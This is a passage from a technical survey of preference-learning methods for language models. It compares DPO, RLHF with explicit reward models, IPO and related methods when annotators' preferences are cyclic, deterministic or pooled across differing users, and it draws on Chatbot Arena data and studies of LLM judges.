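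A positive excess loss does not always lower accuracy. In the example with a clear order and equal sampling, DPO gets every rate wrong but favours the right response in every pair. In the cycle, however, the scores with the lowest logistic loss are not the most accurate. The best predictor for pairs of different responses is right two thirds of the time. Any strict ranking of A, B and C that follows the cycle gets two pairs right and one wrong, for an accuracy of 56%. DPO with equal sampling gets 50%, because it treats all three pairs as ties.

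This accuracy guarantee seems to conflict with a result from Mohri and Zhong, who prove that a neural network can come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss its class allows and still rank a pair wrongly. In their construction, two responses are so similar that every network in the class gives them almost the same score, although annotators always prefer one of them. The best network then has a loss just below 0.693, and a network that ranks the pair wrongly has a loss just above it.

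The results are compatible because they measure excess loss against different baselines. Wills and colleagues compare the loss with the lowest loss any function could achieve, which is zero for a pair with a certain outcome. By that measure, both networks have an excess loss of about 0.693, too large for the bound to guarantee anything about accuracy. A developer who knows only that training has converged is in the position that Mohri and Zhong describe.

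The bounds based on triangle-curl also assume that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, so any two responses that occur must sometimes be compared. The bounds therefore don't apply when annotators never compare A with C. In that case DPO has no excess loss on the recorded pairs but is still badly wrong about A and C. The bounds also require finite log-odds for almost every pair, which excludes comparisons that one response always wins.

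### Comparisons that always go one way

Suppose annotators always pick $y$ over $y'$, and let h be the gap between their implicit rewards. The DPO loss on this pair and its derivative are

$$\ell(h)=\log(1+e^{-h}),\qquad \ell'(h)=-\frac{1}{1+e^{h}}.$$

The derivative is negative for every finite h, so a wider gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap minimises it. By the definition of the implicit reward, the policy satisfies

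$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\,e^{h/\beta}.$$

This ratio goes to infinity as h does, for any positive β, however large. If these are the only two responses, the policy converges on always giving $y$.

Azar and colleagues describe this as the KL penalty weakening as preferences become more deterministic. For a choice rate p below one, the optimal gap is the log-odds of p. With a uniform reference, the policy's odds of giving the better of two responses are therefore $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often the policy gives the better response.

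| Annotators pick the better response | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When β is 10, the penalty keeps the policy close to an even split unless the choice rate is extremely close to one. But small data sets often produce a recorded rate of exactly one. If the true rate is 80% and annotators judge the pair three times, the better response wins all three 51% of the time.

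Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses and one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. At every penalty strength they tried, DPO had converged on always giving A after 18,000 training steps. Their own method, IPO, stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

If C had beaten A instead, the comparisons would form a cycle. The three gaps would have to add up to zero, and the loss would be lowest with all of them at zero, so DPO would return the reference policy even though every recorded outcome was certain. In general, the gaps grow without limit if some group of responses never loses to any response outside it, because raising the whole group's scores always lowers the loss. If every group loses at least one comparison to an outside response, the gaps that minimise the loss are finite.

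The same reasoning applies to a response C that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO pushes its probability to zero however strong the penalty is. The data set they print for this experiment contains only two comparisons, A beating B and B beating A, which would leave C unconstrained. Their result does follow if C also loses once to B, because C's score can then keep falling while A and B stay level. They expect this to be common with language models, because there are so many possible responses that most appear rarely or never.

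Real training stops after a finite number of steps, so the implicit rewards never become infinite. Under plain gradient descent on a single pair, the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A larger β therefore still keeps the policy closer to the reference if training stops early, but how close also depends on when the developer stops.

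## How far do real preference data depart from a single reward?

In 1.8 million human votes on chatbots, one score per model predicts results well on average. Its clearest errors occur when closely related models are compared. Language models that act as judges contradict themselves more often, though much of this inconsistency looks like noise. Neither kind of data measures how often people's goals violate convexity or interpolation.

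### Votes between chatbots

On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or call a tie. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to each. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested that fit on votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024 for 129 models. They expected the fit to fail for near-copies, such as two versions of one model. Voters tell near-copies apart by the few details that differ, so the better one should win more consistently than the scores imply.

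To test this, they multiplied the score difference by a factor that depends on how the two models are related:

$$\log\frac{P(i\succ j)}{P(j\succ i)}=k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j).$$

The factor is 1 for unrelated models, and Bradley–Terry requires it to be 1 for all the others too. The main analysis excludes ties and rarely compared pairs, leaving 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. The last column uses a smaller set of votes cast in 2025 on newer models.

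| Relation between the models | k, 2023–24 | 95% interval | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

A factor of 1.37 in the odds turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The difference in log-odds, about 0.19, is the average curl, as Wills and colleagues define it, around the triangles that the two Llamas form with each shared opponent. The curl of the majority cycle was 2.08, about eleven times as large.

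For unrelated chatbots, direct results matched the results implied by shared opponents almost exactly on average, although errors in individual pairs could cancel out. Bakshi and colleagues also tried more flexible statistical models, including one that can represent cycles. These reduced the average loss on held-out votes by at most 0.02%, and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of chatbots that were missing from the training data. If there are cycles between chatbots, they are too weak or irregular to improve predictions.

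On held-out votes, the plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Correcting this hardly changed the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

These results do not carry over directly to DPO, because an Arena score describes a model across many prompts, whereas DPO's implicit reward scores one response to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues only suggest that DPO may have a similar problem, since developers often take both responses from the same model. In human comparisons of summaries, they estimated a factor of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but the effect did not appear when they used only the training portion of the data.

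### Telling cycles from noise

The Arena result shows that Bradley–Terry can fail without a cycle. Cycles are harder to measure, because even an annotator with consistent scores will produce some by chance. In the harmless wine-stain example, people pick A over B and B over C two times in three, and A over C four times in five. If an annotator judges each pair once, the three picks form a cycle 18% of the time. If the annotator tosses a coin for each pair, they form a cycle 25% of the time. For the true cycle, with rates of 2/3, the figure is still only 33%.

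Repeating the comparisons helps, but it takes many repetitions. Preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity if, whenever A wins at least half the time against B and B does against C, A also does against C. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it does not show that preferences are transitive. Toyoda's test instead takes a violation of transitivity as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it is evidence that preferences are transitive.

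Suppose annotators pick A over B, B over C and A over C, each 60% of the time. By Toyoda's formula, confirming transitivity at the usual 5% level takes about 106 judgements per pair. With only one judgement per pair, the test can never confirm it. Passing the test would not establish that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, because Clara, who picks the better response 90% of the time however much better it is, satisfies this form of transitivity but does not follow Bradley–Terry.

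### Cycles from a single judge

To find cycles in one person's preferences, researchers need that person to judge all three pairs, preferably several times. This is easier with a language model, and developers already use such models as judges, but we cannot infer from a model's cycles how often people have them.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set, showing them each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models that wrote the answers differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 21% to 23%, close to the rate for coin tosses. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, averaged over all instructions, contained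 no cycles among the 20 models ranked.

Other studies give a wide range of figures. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It also notes that some triples cannot reveal a cycle. If B beats both A and C, for example, there is no cycle whether A or C wins the remaining comparison. A rate that excludes such triples is not comparable with one that includes them, because random verdicts would produce cycles half the time if they are excluded and a quarter of the time if they are included.

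Measured intransitivity also depends on how researchers read a judge's verdict. A language model gives a probability to every possible verdict, and researchers can use either the most likely one or the average. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that averaging reduced the share of intransitive triples from 2.6% to 0.7% for GPT-4o and from 23.4% to 4.0% for a small Llama model. Most of the small model's apparent cycles therefore depended on ignoring the strength of its preferences.

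More capable models also seem to have fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the preferences of 20 models and found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Part of this correlation comes from models that favour whichever option appears in a certain position. When the most biased models were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) similarly summarises earlier work as finding that cycles are common and more frequent in weaker judges.

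Even a single model's preference cycles can come from pooling its choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model may follow different consistent rankings on different occasions, so that only the combined record looks inconsistent. Changing the criterion between comparisons has the same effect. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) deliberately builds cycles this way, using responses rated separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so that each response beats the next on a different quality. These data can test whether a method can learn a cycle, but they don't show how common cycles are.

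Some data sets also contain fewer cycles because developers remove them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats cycles as inconsistent labels and corrects or down-weights comparisons that contradict a reward model already aligned with human judgements. This may remove real mistakes, but it also partly accounts for any good Bradley–Terry fit on the cleaned data.

### Why pooling can leave no common score

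A single reward can account for disagreement between annotators. If they split 76 to 24 over two responses, a reward gap of about 1.15 explains the split. A single reward fails when no set of gaps fits several such splits at once, which can happen even if each annotator's preferences follow a reward and all the annotators rank the responses in the same order.

Suppose half the annotators have clear preferences, with a gap of ln 9 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. The other half rank the three in the same order, but their preferences are so weak that they choose almost at random.

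| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Very weak preferences | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled | 70% | 70% | 74.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, from the first two pooled rates | 70% | 70% | 84.5% |

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Pooling averages the probabilities, and because log-odds are not a linear function of probability, the pooled preferences generally don't add up this way.

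The only thing lost in pooling is that the choice rates can no longer be written as a function of score differences. If each annotator ranks policies by expected reward, the average of their rewards still gives a common ranking.

A majority cycle is a more severe failure, because the majority preferences then don't even put the responses in a consistent order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three annotators draw their rankings at random, the probability of some majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The bound depends on the number of responses, although Dong and colleagues describe the result as being about a growing number of annotators.

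The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because most triples of responses would have a clear order even if rankings were random. When three annotators rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18. Twenty responses contain 1,140 triples, so about 63 would be cycles on average, and having none would be very unlikely. Real annotators also share many opinions, which random rankings don't reflect.

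### Finding the average reward

Shirali and colleagues argue that when one policy has to serve different types of user, it should maximise the average of their rewards, minus the usual KL penalty. This again assumes that different people's rewards are measured in comparable units. DPO trained on pooled comparisons generally reaches a different policy, because its implicit rewards follow each response's total wins across those comparisons.

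In one example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 4/3, compared with 1 for medium. But a randomly drawn user picks the medium summary over each alternative 50.3% of the time, so DPO gives medium summaries a slightly higher implicit reward.

More comparisons cannot solve this if nobody records who made them. Suppose six users in ten value answer A 2 points above answer B, and the other four value B 4 points above A. B has the higher average reward, by 0.4 points, yet a random user picks A 54% of the time. The data would look the same if every user valued A 0.14 points above B. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not, in general, enough to determine even which of two answers has the higher average reward.

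They also used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys to estimate how much the choice of compared pairs matters. They estimated rewards for each option from the answers of different groups, then ranked the options by total wins. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the ranking for 306 questions, and the winner for 136. This suggests that the problem does not depend on contrived preferences. But the survey respondents were not judging chatbot answers, and the pairwise choice rates came from a model, not from recorded comparisons.

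If someone from every user type judges each pair, the average reward can be recovered. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward gap between two responses for type u. If the types choose independently by Bradley–Terry, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick the first})}{P(\text{all pick the second})}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}.$$

Among unanimous judgements, the log-odds therefore equal the number of types times the average gap. Shirali and colleagues keep only these judgements and multiply the gap in DPO's loss by the number of types. The method is statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data it finds the best policy for the average reward.

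This wastes a lot of data. If two of four types pick the first response 90% of the time and the other two pick the second 90% of the time, all four agree only 1.6% of the time. The method thus has the least data where people disagree most. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every consistent loss for direct methods of this kind must ignore all judgements on which the types disagree. In their setting, no direct loss can therefore be both consistent and sample-efficient.

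The theorem applies to losses that depend on a pair of responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference policies. A developer can avoid it by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and using the average to relabel the comparisons before running DPO, but this requires fitting reward models.

One test used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and three simulated types who liked different lengths of text. The unanimous-judgement loss modestly raised agreement with the average reward, from 67.4% with ordinary DPO to 71.7%. The researchers redrew the simulated judgements until all three types agreed, so the test did not measure how much discarding data would worsen the results.

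### What a richer representation changes

A reward model converts a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then scores it. If two responses have the same embedding, the model cannot score them differently. Dong and colleagues use this limit to split the excess loss on pooled comparisons into two parts. The embedding loss measures what the model loses by failing to distinguish responses. The agreement cost measures how far the remaining choice rates are from any that scores could produce. Dong and colleagues also extend the split to DPO.

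Suppose the embedding doesn't distinguish A from C in the majority cycle. Averaging over these two responses makes every choice rate 50%. Equal scores fit these rates perfectly, so the whole excess loss of 0.038 is embedding loss. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle remains in the choice rates and the agreement cost is 0.038.

Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As embeddings grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. A person's own joke ratings or sushi rankings can't contain a cycle, so any agreement cost in those two datasets reflects how different people's preferences combine. That cost isn't evidence of majority cycles, because pooled rates can fail to fit Bradley–Terry without one.

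The intermediate optimum needs a different explanation from theirs. An embedding that keeps every old distinction and adds new ones can still give each response its old score, so with unrestricted scores and perfect fitting, the lowest possible total never rises. A rise in the measured total must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or restricted scores. Their split therefore doesn't show that a richer model must make the loss worse.

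### Choices between gambles

People did not choose between distributions of responses in any of these data sets, so the data give no estimate of how often convexity or interpolation fails. Each model in Arena is a policy that can give many answers, but a voter sees only one answer from each. If a site tossed a coin to decide which of two models would answer, the mixture's win rate would be the average of their separate win rates, whatever voters thought about risk. Arena's win rates therefore can't reveal a violation of convexity.

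To find a violation of convexity, researchers would have to describe whole policies. They could ask people to choose between the two policies on which Ann and Ben disagree, the safe short tip and the thorough answer with a 1% risk of poison. They could then mix each policy with the same third policy and ask again. If people reliably switched their choice, as many do in the Allais choices, their preferences would violate convexity.

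Interpolation is harder to test. If Ben rejects a one-in-a-million risk of poisoning, he might still accept one in a billion. A finite series of refusals can show that the acceptable risk is very small, but not that it is zero.

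## Does an explicit reward model cope better?

An explicit reward model does not help when no score fits the comparisons. It gives each response a single number, and developers fit it with the same Bradley–Terry loss that DPO uses, so it can't represent cyclic preferences either. It can help when a reward function explains the comparisons but the policy can't express that reward, or when the data are limited or biased.

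### The same obstacle

In the majority cycle among the concise, friendly and detailed answers (again A, B and C), the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same reward if annotators compare all three pairs equally often. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so reinforcement learning can only reduce the KL penalty. It therefore ends at the reference policy, as DPO does.

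The two methods also agree on other data if the reward model can give any scores, the policy can be any distribution, and the comparisons determine a single best set of score differences. Fitting the reward model finds those differences, and so does DPO, because it minimises the same loss over implicit rewards. By the derivation of DPO, RLHF then turns the differences into the policy that DPO learns.

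This argument holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, so the two methods also make the same errors. For example, if annotators' preferences form the cycle but no one compares A with C, both methods wrongly predict that A beats C.

A larger reward model would not change this, because no set of scores can remove the excess loss that triangle-curl measures. A separate reward model also can't detect Ben's refusal to risk poisoning anyone when annotators compare only single responses, because Ann and Ben choose the same way in those comparisons.

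### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO and RLHF can produce different policies when the policy class is limited. A network with a fixed number of parameters can produce only some policies, and therefore only some implicit rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume a true reward, Bradley–Terry choices and unlimited comparisons, so a reward function does represent the preferences. They prove that DPO selects the implicit reward closest to the true one, in the same weighted sense as when no score fits the comparisons. DPO finds the RLHF policy if the network can produce the true reward, but otherwise its result depends on the mix of pairs compared.

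Their example has three responses, relabelled here so that A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta(A)=\frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(B)=\frac{e^{\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(C)=\frac1Z,\qquad Z=1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}.$$

The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives each response a third of the time. Raising θ makes B more likely relative to C and A less likely. No value of θ can make both A and B more likely than C, although both are better than C.

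Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −βθ, βθ and 0. Suppose almost all comparisons are between B and C. Annotators pick B 73% of the time because its reward is one point higher than C's, and DPO matches that rate by setting βθ to about 1. A's implicit reward is then about two points below B's, so DPO predicts that annotators pick B over A about 88% of the time, but they actually pick A 73% of the time.

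The table shows the resulting policies when β is 10. The last row shows the policy that maximises the RLHF objective with the true reward, using the same one-parameter form.

| Training | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all B–C pairs | 30.1% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 34.8% | 31.9% | 33.3% | 2.01 |
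| DPO, almost all A–B pairs | 35.0% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 2.02 |
| DPO, almost all A–C pairs | 40.2% | 26.9% | 32.9% | 2.07 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 35.1% | 31.6% | 33.3% | 2.02 |

When most pairs compare B with C, DPO reverses the order of A and B and leaves the policy worse than before training. At a β of 1, the same pairs would lower the expected reward to 1.85. When most pairs compare A with C, DPO gets a higher expected reward than RLHF, but the policy moves so far from the reference that the penalty outweighs the gain.

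The example also shows that the coverage Song and colleagues call for is not enough, because DPO can still fail when the reference policy produces each response a third of the time.

RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower the expected reward in this way. The penalty in the RLHF objective is zero at the reference policy, so any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on that objective must have at least as high an expected reward. This holds for any policy class that includes the reference.

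But an explicit reward model helps only if it is more flexible than the policy. A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn the correct gaps from any mix that includes some comparisons of every pair. A reward model with only the single parameter would learn scores of −1, 1 and 0 from mostly B–C pairs, and reinforcement learning would then reach the same bad policy as DPO. Developers often build the reward model from a copy of the language model, so we can't determine from theory alone how large this advantage is in practice.

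The guarantee also holds only if a true reward exists. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C in the majority cycle 20%, 20% and 60% of the time, and annotators never compare A with C. With β at 1, DPO and RLHF both produce a policy that gives these answers about 44%, 22% and 33% of the time. Annotators would prefer the reference policy's answers to this policy's 51.5% of the time.

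### A repair with extra scores

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an extra score δ. Training adds δ to the implicit reward in the DPO loss, so the total can match a true reward that the policy alone can't express. The extra scores have to satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=0,$$

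with the gradient taken at the reference policy. Near the reference, adding such a δ to the reward would not change which policy RLHF prefers.

In the example, the gradients for A, B and C are −1, 1 and 0, so A and B must have the same extra score. We can set C's to zero. The true rewards of A and B are 2 and 1 points above that of C, which gives

$$-\beta\theta+\delta=2,\qquad \beta\theta+\delta=1.$$

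The solution is δ = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5. When β = 10, θ = −0.05, close to the exact RLHF value of −0.053. The mix of pairs no longer matters, provided the comparisons connect all three responses.

The method is harder to justify for a large language model. A data set of n comparisons provides 2n extra scores, but the condition contains one equation for every trainable parameter. If there are far more parameters than comparisons, usually only δ = 0 satisfies all the equations, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore apply the condition as a penalty on each small batch of data and keep the extra scores away from zero, so experiments with this version don't directly test the theorem.

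### Objections that apply to both methods

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy gives the winner of every recorded comparison a higher probability than the loser. The derivation of DPO never uses this condition, and both methods can favour the worse response.

The proof of the "only if" claim shows that raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's lowers the DPO loss. This holds if the losing response never wins. If annotators pick A over B two times in three, the data also contain comparisons that B wins, and raising A's relative probability increases the loss on those. The two effects balance exactly at the RLHF policy. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds without their condition, but argue that DPO would keep widening the gap between the two responses' probabilities forever.

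When one response wins every recorded comparison of a pair, DPO has no finite optimum, whether or not the reference policy meets the paper's condition. The cause is therefore too few comparisons of each pair. The paper's argument also assumes that RLHF has the true reward. A reward model fitted to the same records would have no finite optimum either.

They also describe a failure during training, in which the weight on a comparison shrinks as the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still favours the losing response. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference makes the winner $e^{46.7}$ times less likely than the loser. By the time the policy makes the two equally likely, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to less than 0.01, so further progress is slow.

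Such large ratios do occur. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues report that the log ratio has a standard deviation of 46.7 across recorded pairs, and that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition. The 45.5% figure is hard to interpret. A response with more tokens usually has a lower probability, so a violation may reflect length rather than a bad reference policy. The average reward gap they use is also only 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean that annotators pick the better response 50.5% of the time. Rewards on a more realistic scale would produce fewer violations.

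Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a margin to the loss that pushes the winner's probability above the loser's. The margin changes the goal that DPO and RLHF share, so it doesn't bring DPO closer to RLHF.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They consider a reference policy that is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others, and prove that, under mild conditions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO can improve the poor answers without making the ideal ones worse. For example, if annotators pick A over B two times in three, a developer may want the model to match that rate. If the reference policy already does, DPO with β at 1 doubles the odds of A, and the model gives A 80% of the time.

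RLHF with the same reward also ends at 80%, so a separate reward model would not remove the problem. The objection also depends on what the developer wants, since someone who wants the best answer as often as possible would welcome the change. The proposed method, EXPO, drops the implicit reward and puts the desired terms directly into the loss, so the paper is not an argument for training a reward model.

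An earlier paper, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024), reports a proof that DPO's link between rewards and policies no longer strictly holds once training includes early stopping or weight decay, which keeps parameters small. The problem comes from optimisation, because these techniques restrict the search over policies. Practical RLHF also stops before reaching the exact optimum, so the result does not by itself favour a separate reward model.

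### What a separate reward can regularise

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for reward models in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They consider data in which each response appears in only one comparison, which is common when annotators judge each pair once. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the losing responses become less likely relative to the winning ones, even if the winning ones are also unlikely. A policy could bring the loss close to zero while giving nearly all its probability to responses outside the data.

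A reward model fitted to the same records can also keep widening its gaps. But a developer can regularise it or stop its training separately, then give the policy a finite target. Fisch and colleagues do this by distillation, which trains the policy's implicit rewards to match the differences between explicit rewards:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)+\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

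Suppose response A wins all three of its recorded comparisons with response B, and a regularised reward model gives A a reward ln 4 higher than B's. With β at 1 and a uniform reference, the distilled policy makes A four times as likely as B, however long training continues, whereas DPO would keep increasing that ratio.

If the pairs used for distillation cover all prompts and responses, the distilled policy is the best RLHF policy for the chosen reward. The reward doesn't have to come from a Bradley–Terry model, but someone has to choose it. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the majority cycle with equal sampling gives every response in the cycle the same reward, so distilling that reward returns the reference policy.

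Distillation doesn't automatically solve the coverage problem. If all the pairs contain only A and B, the loss doesn't constrain the probability of C, just as in DPO. But distillation doesn't need a human label for each pair, so a developer can generate examples of C and have the reward model score them, which helps if the scores are accurate.

Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version with several reward models. The policy is trained to match whichever model is closest, with a penalty that grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving any of the reference model's responses approaches zero. The penalty limits how much probability can shift to responses outside the data, a shift that the original DPO loss allows.

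### What the experiments compare

The original experiments favoured DPO. The existing methods that it matched or beat included RLHF with a separate reward model.

Fisch and colleagues tested whether a separate reward model helps without adding reinforcement learning. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel all the pairs. From these they built training sets of 30,000 examples, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. In the full data, the longer summary won 61% of the time among pairs that differed clearly in length. They then trained small PaLM 2 models on these sets and scored the models' summaries with the oracle.

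When the longer summary won half the time or less, every method that distilled a reward model beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. An ensemble of five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model scored highest.

The ensemble had an advantage because the researchers had to know which bias to correct when they trained its members on data with different length biases. The oracle may also favour methods that train a reward model, since all the reward models, including the oracle, started from the same PaLM 2 model. Because the oracle labelled every pair, the preferences came from a single reward function. The experiment therefore tests robustness to biased data and doesn't cover preferences that no reward function can represent.

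The next table includes their test on ordinary dialogue data and the newer results for AuxDPO and CPO. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests.

| Study | Model and measure | DPO | Alternative | Trains a reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisch and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS, win rate against the starting model on helpfulness | 64.2% | Distillation 65.6%, ensemble 65.8% | Yes |
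| Gopalan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | 27.1% | AuxDPO 39.3% | No |
| Gopalan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | AuxDPO 52.0% | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Arena-Hard win rate | 28.9% | CPO 32.6% | No |

On the dialogue data, the advantage of a separate reward model nearly disappears. In direct comparisons with DPO, judged by a Gemini model, distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% of the time and lost 48.2%. Distillation from the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%.

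The 2025 and 2026 results compare DPO with other direct methods, so they can't show that RLHF would have done better. They do support some of the diagnoses. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters, as we would expect if a limited policy class is the problem.

Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference policy worse by training it on losing responses from 20% of the data. DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then 17.2%, compared with 27.6% for CPO. This suggests that a bad reference hurts DPO, but the same penalty would also keep exact RLHF close to that reference.

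Unlike DPO, full RLHF also has the model generate new responses during training. Fisch and colleagues cite several studies in which such online methods did better, especially when the starting policy rarely gave good responses. They also cite evidence that explicit reward models predict preferences on new data more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards. If RLHF does better overall, the reason could therefore be the new responses, the reward model or both.

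RLHF can help with responses missing from the preference data because it generates new responses during training. If annotators compare only A and B and pick A two times in three, DPO can end at a policy that produces A 2% of the time, B 1% and C 97%. In RLHF, the model would generate C, and the objective would count both its reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the reward model scores C the same as B, β is 1 and the reference is uniform, this policy scores −0.93 on the RLHF objective, compared with 0.29 for the best policy. But if the reward model wrongly scores C higher than B by ln 8, the best RLHF policy produces C 73% of the time.

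Collecting comparisons of new responses doesn't make the preferences representable by a reward function. Suppose that in each round a developer collects comparisons of the latest policy's responses and refits the reward model, but keeps the same reference policy. Exact RLHF then produces the same sequence of policies as DPO, including the rotations that a majority cycle can cause.

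## Which methods need no reward, and what do they assume instead?

Methods that drop the reward model train on other numbers instead. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a response's win rate against a fixed opponent, and Nash learning uses its win rate against an opponent that changes during training. Other methods use people's verdicts on batches of behaviour, or several rewards in order of priority. As published, none of these methods handles both choice rates that no scores can reproduce and rankings of gambles that no expected reward can reproduce.

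### A win rate against a fixed opponent

IPO starts from a policy μ that supplies the responses annotators compare. Azar and colleagues look for the policy that beats μ most often without moving far from the reference:

$$\max_\pi\; P(\pi\succ\mu)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\mu)$ is the probability that a random annotator picks a response from π over one from μ. This is the RLHF objective with a particular reward, $r(y)=P(y\succ\mu)$, and Azar and colleagues note that RLHF with this reward would be the standard way to optimise it. The best policy therefore has the familiar form

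$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\mu)/\beta}.$$

So IPO does have a reward. Unlike DPO's, this reward exists for any table of choice rates, including one that contains a cycle, because it doesn't have to fit the result of each pair.

As in DPO, developers can avoid computing the reward. Let h be the log of the winner's probability ratio to the reference, minus the same quantity for the loser. The IPO loss is

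$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

If annotators pick one response over another with probability p, the loss on that pair is lowest when the gap in its favour is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. This gap is finite even when p = 1. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over two responses and annotators always prefer the same one. The trained policy then produces the preferred response 99% of the time when β is 0.1, 62% when β is 1 and 51% when β is 10. DPO would produce it 100% of the time in all three cases.

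On the majority cycle among the concise, friendly and detailed answers (A, B and C), IPO does no better than DPO. If μ gives the three answers equally often, each has a 50% win rate against μ, so IPO returns the reference policy. If μ gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, their win rates are 50%, 43% and 57% respectively. With a uniform reference and β at 0.1, IPO then gives C 56% of the time, because C beats A, the answer μ gives most often. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses IPO because its formula keeps the influence of the sampling policy separate from that of the reference.

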